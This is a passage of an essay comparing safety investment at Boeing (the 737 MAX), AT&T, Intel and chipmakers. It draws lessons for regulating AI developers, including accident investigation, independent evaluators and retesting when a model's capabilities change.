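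Blame for a crash can also spread to other airlines. Savage describes Taiwanese data in which monthly demand for the airline involved fell by about 22% for two and a half months after a crash, while demand for other airlines temporarily fell by 5%.

### The 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft to replace its 737, which dates from the 1960s. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, agreed to buy 260 Airbus jets. Boeing decided it couldn't wait for a new design, and the next month it launched the 737 MAX, a 737 with larger engines.

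Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without extra simulator training, which is expensive. In September 2020, the US House transportation committee reported that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Boeing therefore had a reason to keep the MAX similar to earlier 737s, or at least to make it look similar.

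The larger engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose back down. Boeing first designed MCAS to work only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

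In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing kept assuming that airline pilots would respond within a few seconds. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and training. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after takeoff. A faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS on both flights. The crashes killed all 346 people on the two aircraft, 31% of the on-board deaths Boeing counts in jet accidents worldwide for 2016–2025.

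Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. These included the reliance on one sensor and the lack of information for pilots, but also a badly calibrated sensor and mistakes by the airline's mechanics and crew. So Boeing wasn't solely responsible, though an aircraft maker has to expect that sensors will sometimes fail and pilots will sometimes react slowly.

### How Boeing came to check its own work

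Before a new type of airliner can carry passengers, the FAA has to certify that its design meets safety standards. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the work. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

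Delegation gives the work to the people who know the aircraft best, but Boeing pays them and decides on their promotion. The House committee found that at least four of these employees knew about the 10-second test and that none of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

Boeing also misled the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed. The FAA depended on Boeing for information, but these officials made their decision without being told that MCAS would work at low speeds. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines.

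### Did Boeing underinvest?

The crash figures alone don't settle the question. Boeing reports 0.27 fatal hull losses (aircraft destroyed in accidents that killed someone) per million flights for the MAX and 0.04 for the A320neo family, but these rates are based on only three losses, two for the MAX and one for the neo. If the two models had been equally safe, there would still have been about a 13% chance of the MAX having at least two of the three.

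The costs and benefits are better evidence. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, a fleet of 4,800 MAX aircraft would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing roughly 2,900 people. At $10 million per death, roughly the value American regulators were using, the harm totals $29 billion, or about $6 million per aircraft.

The Southwest contract suggests that simulator training cost the airline about $1 million per aircraft. At that price, the training would have been worthwhile even if it prevented only one crash in six. Software that compared the two sensors would probably have cost much less. By this test, Boeing clearly underinvested. The FAA made its estimate only after the first crash, but Boeing had seen the simulator result six years earlier.

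Boeing also invested less in safety than would have maximized its profits. In January 2020 it estimated that the MAX crisis would cost it more than $18 billion. That is around five times the harm done by the two crashes, which was about $3.5 billion counting only the deaths. If Boeing had judged the risk correctly, it would have fixed MCAS even if it cared only about money.

Stronger penalties for Boeing might have made little difference, because its managers misjudged the risk and information about it didn't reach people who could have acted on it. The managers' own interests also differed from the company's. The savings came immediately, whereas the first crash came about seven years after the MAX's launch. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job in December 2019 but left with about $62 million in pay and benefits. Savage similarly argues that airlines that cut back on precautions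 save money immediately, while the crashes come at unpredictable times, perhaps years later.

That penalty came mainly from the grounding that regulators around the world imposed after the second crash, rather than from customers acting on their own. In the United States, the grounding lasted 20 months.

### Did the duopoly soften the penalty?

An airline that lost confidence in the MAX could realistically turn only to Airbus, which had few aircraft available for early delivery. At the end of 2018 Airbus had unfilled orders for 7,577 aircraft and was delivering 800 a year, so a new customer could face a wait of more than nine years unless Airbus expanded production or another airline gave up its place. Switching would also have meant retraining pilots and mechanics. In June 2019, while the MAX was grounded with no date for its return, the parent company of British Airways signed a letter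 of intent to buy 200 MAX aircraft.

Boeing still lost business. Airlines cancelled hundreds of MAX orders in 2020, and Airbus has delivered more aircraft than Boeing every year since 2019. The long order books delayed this penalty and probably reduced it. But they might also have made the grounding more costly for Boeing, because airlines pay most of an aircraft's price on delivery and Boeing couldn't deliver the MAX.

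It is harder to say whether a different number of makers would have prevented the crashes. A monopolist wouldn't have had to rush out an answer to the A320neo, but its customers would have had no other maker to buy from. More makers might not have helped either. In the early 1970s, when there were three large American makers, McDonnell Douglas was racing to sell its DC-10 against Lockheed's TriStar. A DC-10 cargo door blew out over Canada in 1972, and the FAA accepted the company's promise to fix the problem instead of issuing a binding order. In 1974 the same kind of failure brought down a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people.

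In both races, a maker knew about a dangerous weakness in a new aircraft and a regulator trusted the maker too much. Rivalry created the hurry, but Airbus faced much the same rivalry as Boeing and had no comparable failure with the A320neo. The number of competitors seems to matter less than whether someone independent can see a problem and stop the aircraft from flying.

### The door plug and Boeing's position in 2026

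After the MAX crashes, Congress tightened the rules on delegation. Manufacturers now have to disclose safety-critical systems to the FAA, and the FAA has to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. The next failure was in manufacturing rather than design. On January 5, 2024, a door plug blew out on an Alaska Airlines flight, though nobody died. A door plug is a panel that fills the space for an exit the airline doesn't need.

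The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that workers had removed the plug to allow a repair and put it back without its four main bolts. Nobody had recorded the removal, so nobody checked the bolts. In June 2025 the board blamed Boeing for failing to adequately train, guide and oversee its workers, and criticized the FAA for ineffective supervision. Cró and colleagues report that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 tests in an FAA audit of MAX production.

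The FAA then used a penalty that doesn't depend on customers having an alternative. It limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month, so poor quality cost Boeing money even with a long order book. In autumn 2025 it raised the limit to 42 and let Boeing resume some of the final checks on individual aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA. Loosening these restrictions may be justified, because the FAA can't inspect every aircraft forever, but the FAA had also become less strict with Boeing before the MAX.

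### Lessons for AI

Aviation is close to the best case for market discipline, because most of the harm falls on customers. In the accidents Boeing counts for 2016–2025, 94% of those killed were aboard the jet. Passengers can choose another airline, and airlines can, with difficulty, choose another manufacturer. Boeing still left out a cheap precaution. We should expect market discipline to be even weaker when AI harms people who aren't the developer's customers.

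A crash is also impossible to hide. Investigators recover the flight recorders, publish the cause and have no stake in protecting the maker. An AI developer can have a serious failure inside its own data centre that no outsider hears about, and no body with comparable powers routinely investigates AI accidents. An AI version of the National Transportation Safety Board would let every developer learn from one developer's accident, as Airbus can learn from Boeing's. Embedded evaluators could do some of this work, provided developers can't control what the evaluators publish.

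But learning from accidents works only if the early ones are survivable. Airliners make more than 35 million flights a year, and engineers have spent decades turning failures into standards. Developers would have no earlier cases of a shared catastrophe to learn from, and perhaps no later chance to apply the lesson. The MAX also shows how a firm can overlook a danger that its own tests have revealed, so the argument that developers will be careful because they would lose everything is weaker than it seems.

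Type certification is the hardest part of aviation regulation to copy for AI. The FAA approves a particular design, and the maker can then build it for decades. AI developers release new models every few months, and one model can do thousands of different jobs. A test that took years would be useless because the model would be replaced before the test ended. A quick test required only for "new" models would tempt developers to describe big changes as small ones, as Boeing was tempted to do. It would be safer to require new tests whenever a model's capabilities or access to outside systems change substantially, even if the developer calls the change an update.

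## Did telephone companies and chipmakers spend too little or too much?

Telephones and computer chips rarely kill anyone when they fail, so their makers have less to fear from a failure than Boeing did. AT&T was a regulated monopoly for most of the twentieth century, while Intel has dominated PC processors since the 1980s with few serious rivals. As with aircraft, the test is whether another dollar of precautions would have prevented more than a dollar of harm. By that test, though, AT&T may have spent too much.

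### When regulators reward building

Until 1984, AT&T's Bell System included most of America's local telephone companies, the main long-distance network and the factories that made its equipment. Regulators let it charge enough to cover its running costs and earn a set percentage on its capital, the money it had invested in exchanges, cables and buildings. Averch and Johnson (1962) showed that this kind of regulation can lead a monopoly to use too much capital.

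If investors want a return of 8% and regulators allow 10%, a company with $10 billion invested earns $200 million a year above the cost of its capital. Building another $1 billion of backup exchanges can add $20 million a year to that, even if customers don't think the exchanges are worth the money. The company can raise its prices to cover them because regulators had been holding prices below what a monopoly could charge. Regulators could refuse to count unnecessary equipment, but they depended on AT&T to tell them what the network needed.

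Let *r* be the cost of capital and *s* the higher return that regulators allow. An unregulated company invests until the last dollar of capital brings in *r* a year. The regulated one continues until it brings in only

*r* − λ(*s* − *r*)/(1 − λ).

Here λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is how much the company's profit would rise if regulators let it earn one more dollar. If λ is ½ in the example, the company keeps investing until the last $100 brings in $6 a year, even though that $100 costs $8 a year. If regulators allowed less than 8%, the company would invest too little, because every new exchange would lose money.

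Economists disagree about whether the Bell System overinvested. Schankerman and Nadiri (1984), in *Restricted Cost Functions and the Rate of Return To Quasi-Fixed Factors*, estimated how much the company saved on other costs, such as wages, by adding capital between 1947 and 1976. The return was only about 4.5% a year, which suggests substantial overinvestment. Research and development returned 10–15%, so the company seems to have spent too little on it, though this result is less certain. Vinod and Raj (1988), in *Economic Issues in Bell System Divestiture*, used other statistical methods and found no excess capital. They suspected that the company had overspent on skilled labour instead. Mirucki (1980), in *A Study of the Averch-Johnson Hypothesis in the Telecommunications Industry*, found excess capital at Bell Canada, but the result depended on choices such as how to divide up the years.

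These studies are about capital in general, which is only loosely related to reliability. Under Schankerman and Nadiri's method, a backup cable that prevents outages but saves no wages can look like wasted capital, even if customers value it.

Kuhn (1997), a computer scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that for decades AT&T expected its switches, the machines that connect calls, to be out of service for no more than two hours in 40 years, or three minutes a year. If an hour without a telephone costs a customer $5, cutting failures from an hour a year to three minutes is worth $4.75 a year, and eliminating the last three minutes is worth only 25 cents. Because AT&T was a monopoly that earned a return on every backup part, it had a reason to keep adding them long after customers would have stopped paying for the improvement.

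But AT&T didn't spend enough on every kind of reliability. Although it supposedly overbuilt, it didn't build enough in New York, the country's largest city. In 1969 the New York Times called the city's telephone service "miserable" and "wretched", according to Noam's *The Quality of Regulation in Regulating Quality*. Noam blames maintenance problems, a shortage of skills and AT&T's headquarters, which had underestimated demand.

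Customers' later choices suggest that they might have accepted less reliable telephone service. *20 percent of US households think landline phones are an important telecom* (2016) describes a RAND survey in which mobile service was about 3.5 times as important to the average consumer as a landline, even though mobile calls are more likely to drop. However, mobile customers were also paying for portability, so it is hard to infer from this how much they valued reliability by itself.

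The Bell System probably made its switches more reliable than its customers would have paid for, but the evidence is weak. Even if it did, the extra reliability may have been worthwhile, because it also benefits people other than the customer, such as the neighbours of someone who telephones the fire brigade.

### Safety as a reason to exclude rivals

Averch and Johnson also predicted that a company regulated this way would expand into other regulated markets, even at a loss, and might drive out cheaper producers. AT&T kept rivals away from its telephones by forbidding customers to attach anything it hadn't supplied.

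One device that broke the rule was the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby couldn't overhear. More than 125,000 had gone into use since 1921. When telephone companies told customers and shops that the cup was forbidden, its maker complained in December 1948 to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service. The FCC took seven years to decide and sided with AT&T. It accepted that the cup didn't physically damage the network, but objected that the cup could make the speaker quieter and less clear.

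In *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (Bazelon, 1956), a federal appeals court overturned the decision. It pointed out that callers could get the same muffled sound by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and that this affected only the two people on the call. It held that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". By then, some distributors had stopped selling the cup.

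The next case was about an electrical device, Thomas Carter's Carterfone, which let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on the telephone. AT&T argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the system to keep it working. According to Temin, Bernard Strassburg, an FCC official, required AT&T to explain exactly how the network would be harmed. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968), the FCC concluded that AT&T had not shown any need to ban harmless devices. AT&T could still exclude harmful ones or set reasonable technical standards.

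AT&T's new rules let customers connect their own equipment, but generally only through a protective device that AT&T supplied. The FCC received complaints that the rules still banned some equipment whether or not it did harm. In April 1973, a study of 1,523 equipment problems, based on AT&T's data, concluded that customers' equipment had made service worse. Five weeks later, the FCC said the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own, according to History of Computer Communications. By the end of the 1970s, customers could plug in any equipment that met the FCC's standards.

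AT&T was raising its rivals' costs, but its network was also vulnerable because it sent control signals as tones on the same line as the conversation. In the 1960s and 1970s, hobbyists used home-made "blue boxes" to imitate the tones and make free calls. The equipment rule did little to stop them, because people willing to steal calls would also ignore a rule on attachments. In 1976, AT&T began moving the control signals to a separate channel, which was a much better solution.

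An AI developer that keeps outside tools or researchers away from its models for safety reasons should have to answer Strassburg's question too, by explaining what would go wrong and why a published standard couldn't prevent it.

### The outages of 1990 and 1991

On January 15, 1990, about half of the long-distance calls on AT&T's network failed to go through, as Sims (1990), in *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance*, reported. Burke (1995), in *All Circuits are Busy Now*, explains how the failure spread:

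1. A switch in New York reset itself for a few seconds, which was routine, and then began sending out the calls that had piled up.
2. Two of its messages reached another switch less than a hundredth of a second apart. Because of a one-line programming error, the second message overwrote important data.
3. That switch detected the damage and reset itself. When it came back, its own backlog of messages did the same to other switches.

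All 114 switches ran the same software, so all were vulnerable. The failure lasted nine hours and blocked more than 50 million calls.

The Los Angeles Times article *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* (1990) reports that the error was apparently in a feature AT&T had added to make the network more reliable. The breakdown badly embarrassed AT&T, which had been using its reliability to win customers back from MCI and Sprint. Burke puts its lost revenue at more than $60 million. But its chairman said it had no legal duty to compensate businesses for their losses, and at first its operators refused to tell customers how to reach a rival's network.

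It is hard to call this underinvestment. AT&T had tested the software thoroughly, and according to Kuhn, about half of the software in telephone switches is there to detect and correct errors. More spending of the same kind might have added another bug. Customers needed a network that ran different software, such as MCI's or Sprint's. Copies of a single AI model have the same problem as AT&T's switches, since a message that makes one fail may make them all fail.

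By then, the courts had broken up the Bell System. From 1984, AT&T kept the long-distance business, while seven regional companies took over its local monopolies. Noam found that service had stayed about the same or improved slightly, though many people had feared it would get worse. Between 1985 and 1988, for example, the share of local telephone operations that met the FCC's standard for dial tones rose from 97.6% to 98.8%. But residential customers waited slightly longer for some installations.

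Averages like these can hide rare but very large failures. GAO's *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), a report by Congress's audit office, counted 1,006 outages in 1990 and 1991 that each affected at least 10,000 customers for 15 minutes or more. Software problems caused only a fifth of the outages, but those outages affected 37 million of the 69 million customers who lost service. The number of outages affecting at least 50,000 customers for half an hour rose from 24 in April–September 1990 to 43 in the same months of 1991 and 54 in 1992.

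The break-up may not have caused this rise. Nobody had counted outages before 1990, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Kraushaar notes that new equipment concentrated traffic on fewer facilities, so a single failure could cut off many more people. And about 80% of the outages happened at local companies, most of which were still monopolies.

Regulators were also moving from limiting a company's return on capital to capping its prices. A company under a price cap keeps whatever it saves, so it has a reason to cut corners, whereas the limit on returns had given it a reason to overbuild. Kraushaar describes widespread concern about corner-cutting when the FCC introduced price caps for local companies.

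Some of the harm fell on people who weren't the telephone company's customers. In September 1991, an AT&T outage in New York cut off air traffic controllers' communications. GAO reports that airlines cancelled or delayed 1,174 flights, inconveniencing 85,000 passengers. The FCC planned to ask companies for safeguards to stop failures from spreading. But one of its officials said that only Congress could require the companies to cooperate more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations*.

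In February 1992 the FCC began requiring companies to report large outages. Kuhn used two years of these reports to estimate that the network was available more than 99.999% of the time, so the average customer lost about five minutes of service a year. Overloads caused 44% of the downtime. Companies could have prevented most of that by building more capacity, but chose not to because of the cost. Kuhn thinks the industry had found a balance that customers accepted, though customers of a local monopoly didn't have much choice.

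### Salt Typhoon

Callers at least notice when service is unreliable, but they can't tell whether anyone is spying on them. Most telephone companies adopted Signalling System No. 7, a separate network for control signals. Its designers assumed that only a few trustworthy companies would ever have access, so it doesn't check who sent a message. In 2014, researchers showed that someone with access could use it to track mobile phones and intercept calls and texts.

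In 2024, American officials discovered that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers they link to the Chinese government, had broken into at least nine American telecoms companies, including AT&T and Verizon. The hackers collected records of a huge number of calls and intercepted some politicians' conversations. They mostly got in through routers and stolen passwords rather than through the signalling system, but they benefited from the same habit of trusting anyone already inside the network. A White House official said that in one case, an administrator's account had access to more than 100,000 routers.

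This looks like underinvestment. In August 2025, security agencies from the United States and its allies said that the hackers had relied on publicly known flaws, for which fixes were generally available. Installing those fixes and limiting what one account can do are fairly cheap. T-Mobile said that hackers had tried to reach it through another company's network, and that it had quickly cut the connection. Noam had warned of a similar problem with sound quality, which one careless company can ruin despite the work of every other company that handles a call.

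Much of the harm fell on the government and on people who had called a customer of one of these companies, and who couldn't respond by changing their own provider. In January 2025, the FCC ruled that existing law required the companies to secure their networks, but it withdrew the ruling in November after the companies had promised improvements.

### A flaw that anyone could check

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, traced errors in his calculations to Intel's new Pentium processor. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 is 1.33382, but the Pentium's answer was 1.33374. The chip looked up part of each answer in a table that had five wrong entries.

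Intel had already found the flaw and was planning to correct it in later chips without telling customers. When the news spread in November, Intel offered replacements only to people who could show that they needed one. It estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would see an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold Pentium computers but was also developing a rival processor, said an error could happen every 24 days and stopped shipping the computers. The estimates differed by a factor of about 400,000, mainly because the companies made different assumptions about how people used spreadsheets.

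On December 20 Intel agreed to replace any flawed Pentium on request. The episode cost it $475 million, about 4% of that year's revenue. Intel later began publishing lists of its processors' known faults and put more work into proving mathematically that its arithmetic circuits were correct.

Checking the table would have cost almost nothing compared with $475 million, so Intel would have profited from spending more on checking. But there is little evidence that the errors did much damage, and most owners never asked for a replacement, so the penalty was probably much larger than the harm. It was so large partly because anyone with a Pentium could reproduce the error and IBM had a commercial reason to publicize it.

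### Spectre and Meltdown

The next famous flaws were invisible to customers. A processor would waste a lot of time if it always waited for data from memory, so it guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early, a technique called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. A hostile program can work out what the discarded instructions had read by timing how quickly the processor fetches different items.

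Meltdown used this to read the operating system's protected memory. Spectre caused other programs to leak private data. The danger was greatest on cloud servers, where one customer's program might read the passwords of another customer on the same machine. Meltdown affected nearly every Intel processor since 1995 and a few designs by other companies. Spectre affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm.

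Customers compared processors by speed, so each chipmaker had a reason to adopt the same shortcuts. There is no sign that the companies agreed to neglect isolation between programs. They had some warning, because researchers had shown in 2005 that a program could steal secrets by timing cache accesses.

Google's researchers told the three companies about Spectre in June 2017. The chipmakers and the main operating-system developers then spent seven months secretly preparing fixes, which they planned to announce together on January 9, 2018. Reporters and outside programmers began to work out what was happening, and the companies disclosed the flaw on January 3.

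This is a good example of rivals cooperating on safety, since an earlier announcement would have helped attackers before any fix was ready. But the secrecy favoured the companies that knew. Intel told some large customers, reportedly including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. Smaller cloud providers had to catch up after the announcement.

The fixes also made computers slower. Intel's first tests on servers found slowdowns of zero to 25%, depending on the task. If the average was 5% and the world spends $100 billion a year on servers, the fixes would cost about $5 billion a year and would be worthwhile only if they prevented at least that much harm. Nobody has publicly documented a major theft through either flaw, though that may be because the fixes worked.

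The right amount of isolation also depends on who shares the computer. Someone who runs only trusted programs might reasonably switch off the fixes, and Linux has a setting for this. A cloud provider can't leave that decision to each customer, because one customer's choice could harm others on the same computer.

Customers barely punished Intel. Its shares fell about 3% on January 3 while AMD's rose 5%, but Intel's revenue grew 13% in 2018, to a record $70.8 billion. AMD had a tiny share of the server market, and its chips were vulnerable to Spectre too. Some customers may even have bought more Intel processors to make up for the lost speed. Intel began building protection against Meltdown into new chips later that year. Researchers have kept finding related flaws, including one in Intel's chips and another in AMD's in 2023.

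The chipmakers probably spent too little on looking for these flaws. Intel's research budget was $13 billion in 2017, but a few small outside teams found what its own engineers had missed. The designs themselves were much less clearly a mistake, given how much speed customers gained from them.

### Intel's unstable processors

By 2024 AMD had become a much stronger competitor, and Intel had another fault to deal with. Some of its 13th- and 14th-generation desktop processors, released in 2022 and 2023, began to crash after months of use. In July 2024 Intel said that the chips' control software had been setting the voltage too high. The excess voltage gradually damaged the chips. An update could prevent further damage but couldn't repair a chip, so Intel extended its warranty by two years.

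Customers couldn't tell what caused the crashes. Games often displayed an error saying they had run out of video memory, so players blamed the graphics card or the game. Game developers could more easily identify the problem because they could compare crash reports from thousands of computers. One developer announced that it was moving its servers to AMD.

AMD's share of desktop processor shipments rose from about 23% to 29% in the third quarter of 2024, although this wasn't all due to the crashes. Competition therefore probably made the fault more expensive for Intel. But it may also have contributed to the fault, since Intel had set these chips to run at very high speeds to compete with AMD.

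### Chemicals in chip plants

Chip plants use solvents, acids and toxic gases. Their clean rooms are designed to keep dust off the chips, which doesn't necessarily protect the workers from fumes. In theory, workers demand higher pay for dangerous jobs, which gives their employer a reason to reduce the danger. But this works only if the workers know about the danger.

By the early 1980s, animal experiments had shown that some glycol ethers, a group of solvents common in chipmaking, could harm reproduction. In 1988, Harris Pastides and colleagues reported that in two production areas of a Massachusetts chip plant, 31% and 39% of women's pregnancies had ended in miscarriage, compared with 18% among unexposed women. The study covered few pregnancies, but two larger studies, funded by IBM and the industry's trade association, also found more miscarriages among production workers. American chipmakers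 then replaced these solvents, mostly by the mid-1990s. In 2017, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that some Asian plants had kept using them for much longer.

The evidence on cancer is mixed. Large industry-funded studies in the United States found no clear increase in cancer deaths. In 2019, a South Korean government agency found that women in chip plants developed leukaemia about one and a half times as often as workers in general. In 2018, Samsung apologized to sick workers and agreed to pay them up to 150 million won each (about $130,000), but it did not accept that its plants had caused their illnesses.

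The case that chipmakers spent too little on safety is strong for glycol ethers, because there had been a warning and safer solvents were available. A woman who had a miscarriage could rarely have known the cause, since miscarriages are common anyway. American workers also generally can't sue their employer over a workplace illness and have to claim limited compensation instead.

### What the cases have in common

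The table includes Boeing's 737 MAX for comparison. The confidence ratings are judgments about how likely each verdict is to be right.

| Case | Market | Who bore the harm | Could customers see it? | Who regulated | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell System's switches, before 1984 | Monopoly | Callers, and people who relied on their calls | Yes | FCC and states | Too much; low |
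| New York telephone service, 1969 | Monopoly | Callers | Yes | State | Too little; high |
| AT&T outage, 1990 | One leader, two main rivals | Callers and businesses | Yes | FCC, lightly | Unclear |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | Three large mobile companies and others | Callers, their contacts and the government | No | FCC, lightly | Too little; fairly high |
| Pentium, 1994 | One leader, small rivals | Customers | Yes, once they knew where to look | No specific regulator | Too little, with little harm; medium |
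| Spectre and Meltdown, 2018 | One leader in PCs and servers | Computer users and people whose data they held | No | No specific regulator | Too little research on flaws; medium |
| Intel's unstable processors, 2024 | Two firms | Customers | The crashes, but not the cause | No specific regulator | Too little; medium |
| Glycol ethers, 1980s | Many firms | Workers | No | Workplace safety agencies | Too little; high |
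| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | Two firms | Mostly passengers | Only after the crashes | FAA | Too little; high |

The number of firms doesn't explain very well whether companies spent too little or too much. Chipmakers underinvested in worker safety when the industry had many firms, and AT&T neglected New York when it had no rivals. The visibility of a failure seems to matter more, at least for the size of the penalty. Intel paid $475 million for an error that anyone could reproduce, but had record sales after flaws that let strangers read private data. Overinvestment is likely only in the case where regulators paid the company to build.

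These are famous cases rather than a random sample, so they can't show how often companies underinvest. Excess caution is easy to miss because hardly anyone writes about a processor that was 1% slower than it needed to be. Suppose chipmakers made 1,000 design decisions, half slightly too cautious and half slightly too careless. If ten of the careless decisions led to scandals, a historian who studied only scandals would find underinvestment every time.

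Hindsight also makes it harder to judge whether a company spent enough. Checking the Pentium's table looks very cheap now that we know where the error was, but Intel's engineers had a whole processor to check. The case against Boeing is stronger because its own test pilot had found the danger years before the crashes.

A complete record of failures would be much better evidence than a list of scandals. Kuhn could compare the causes of large telephone outages only because the FCC had made every company report them.
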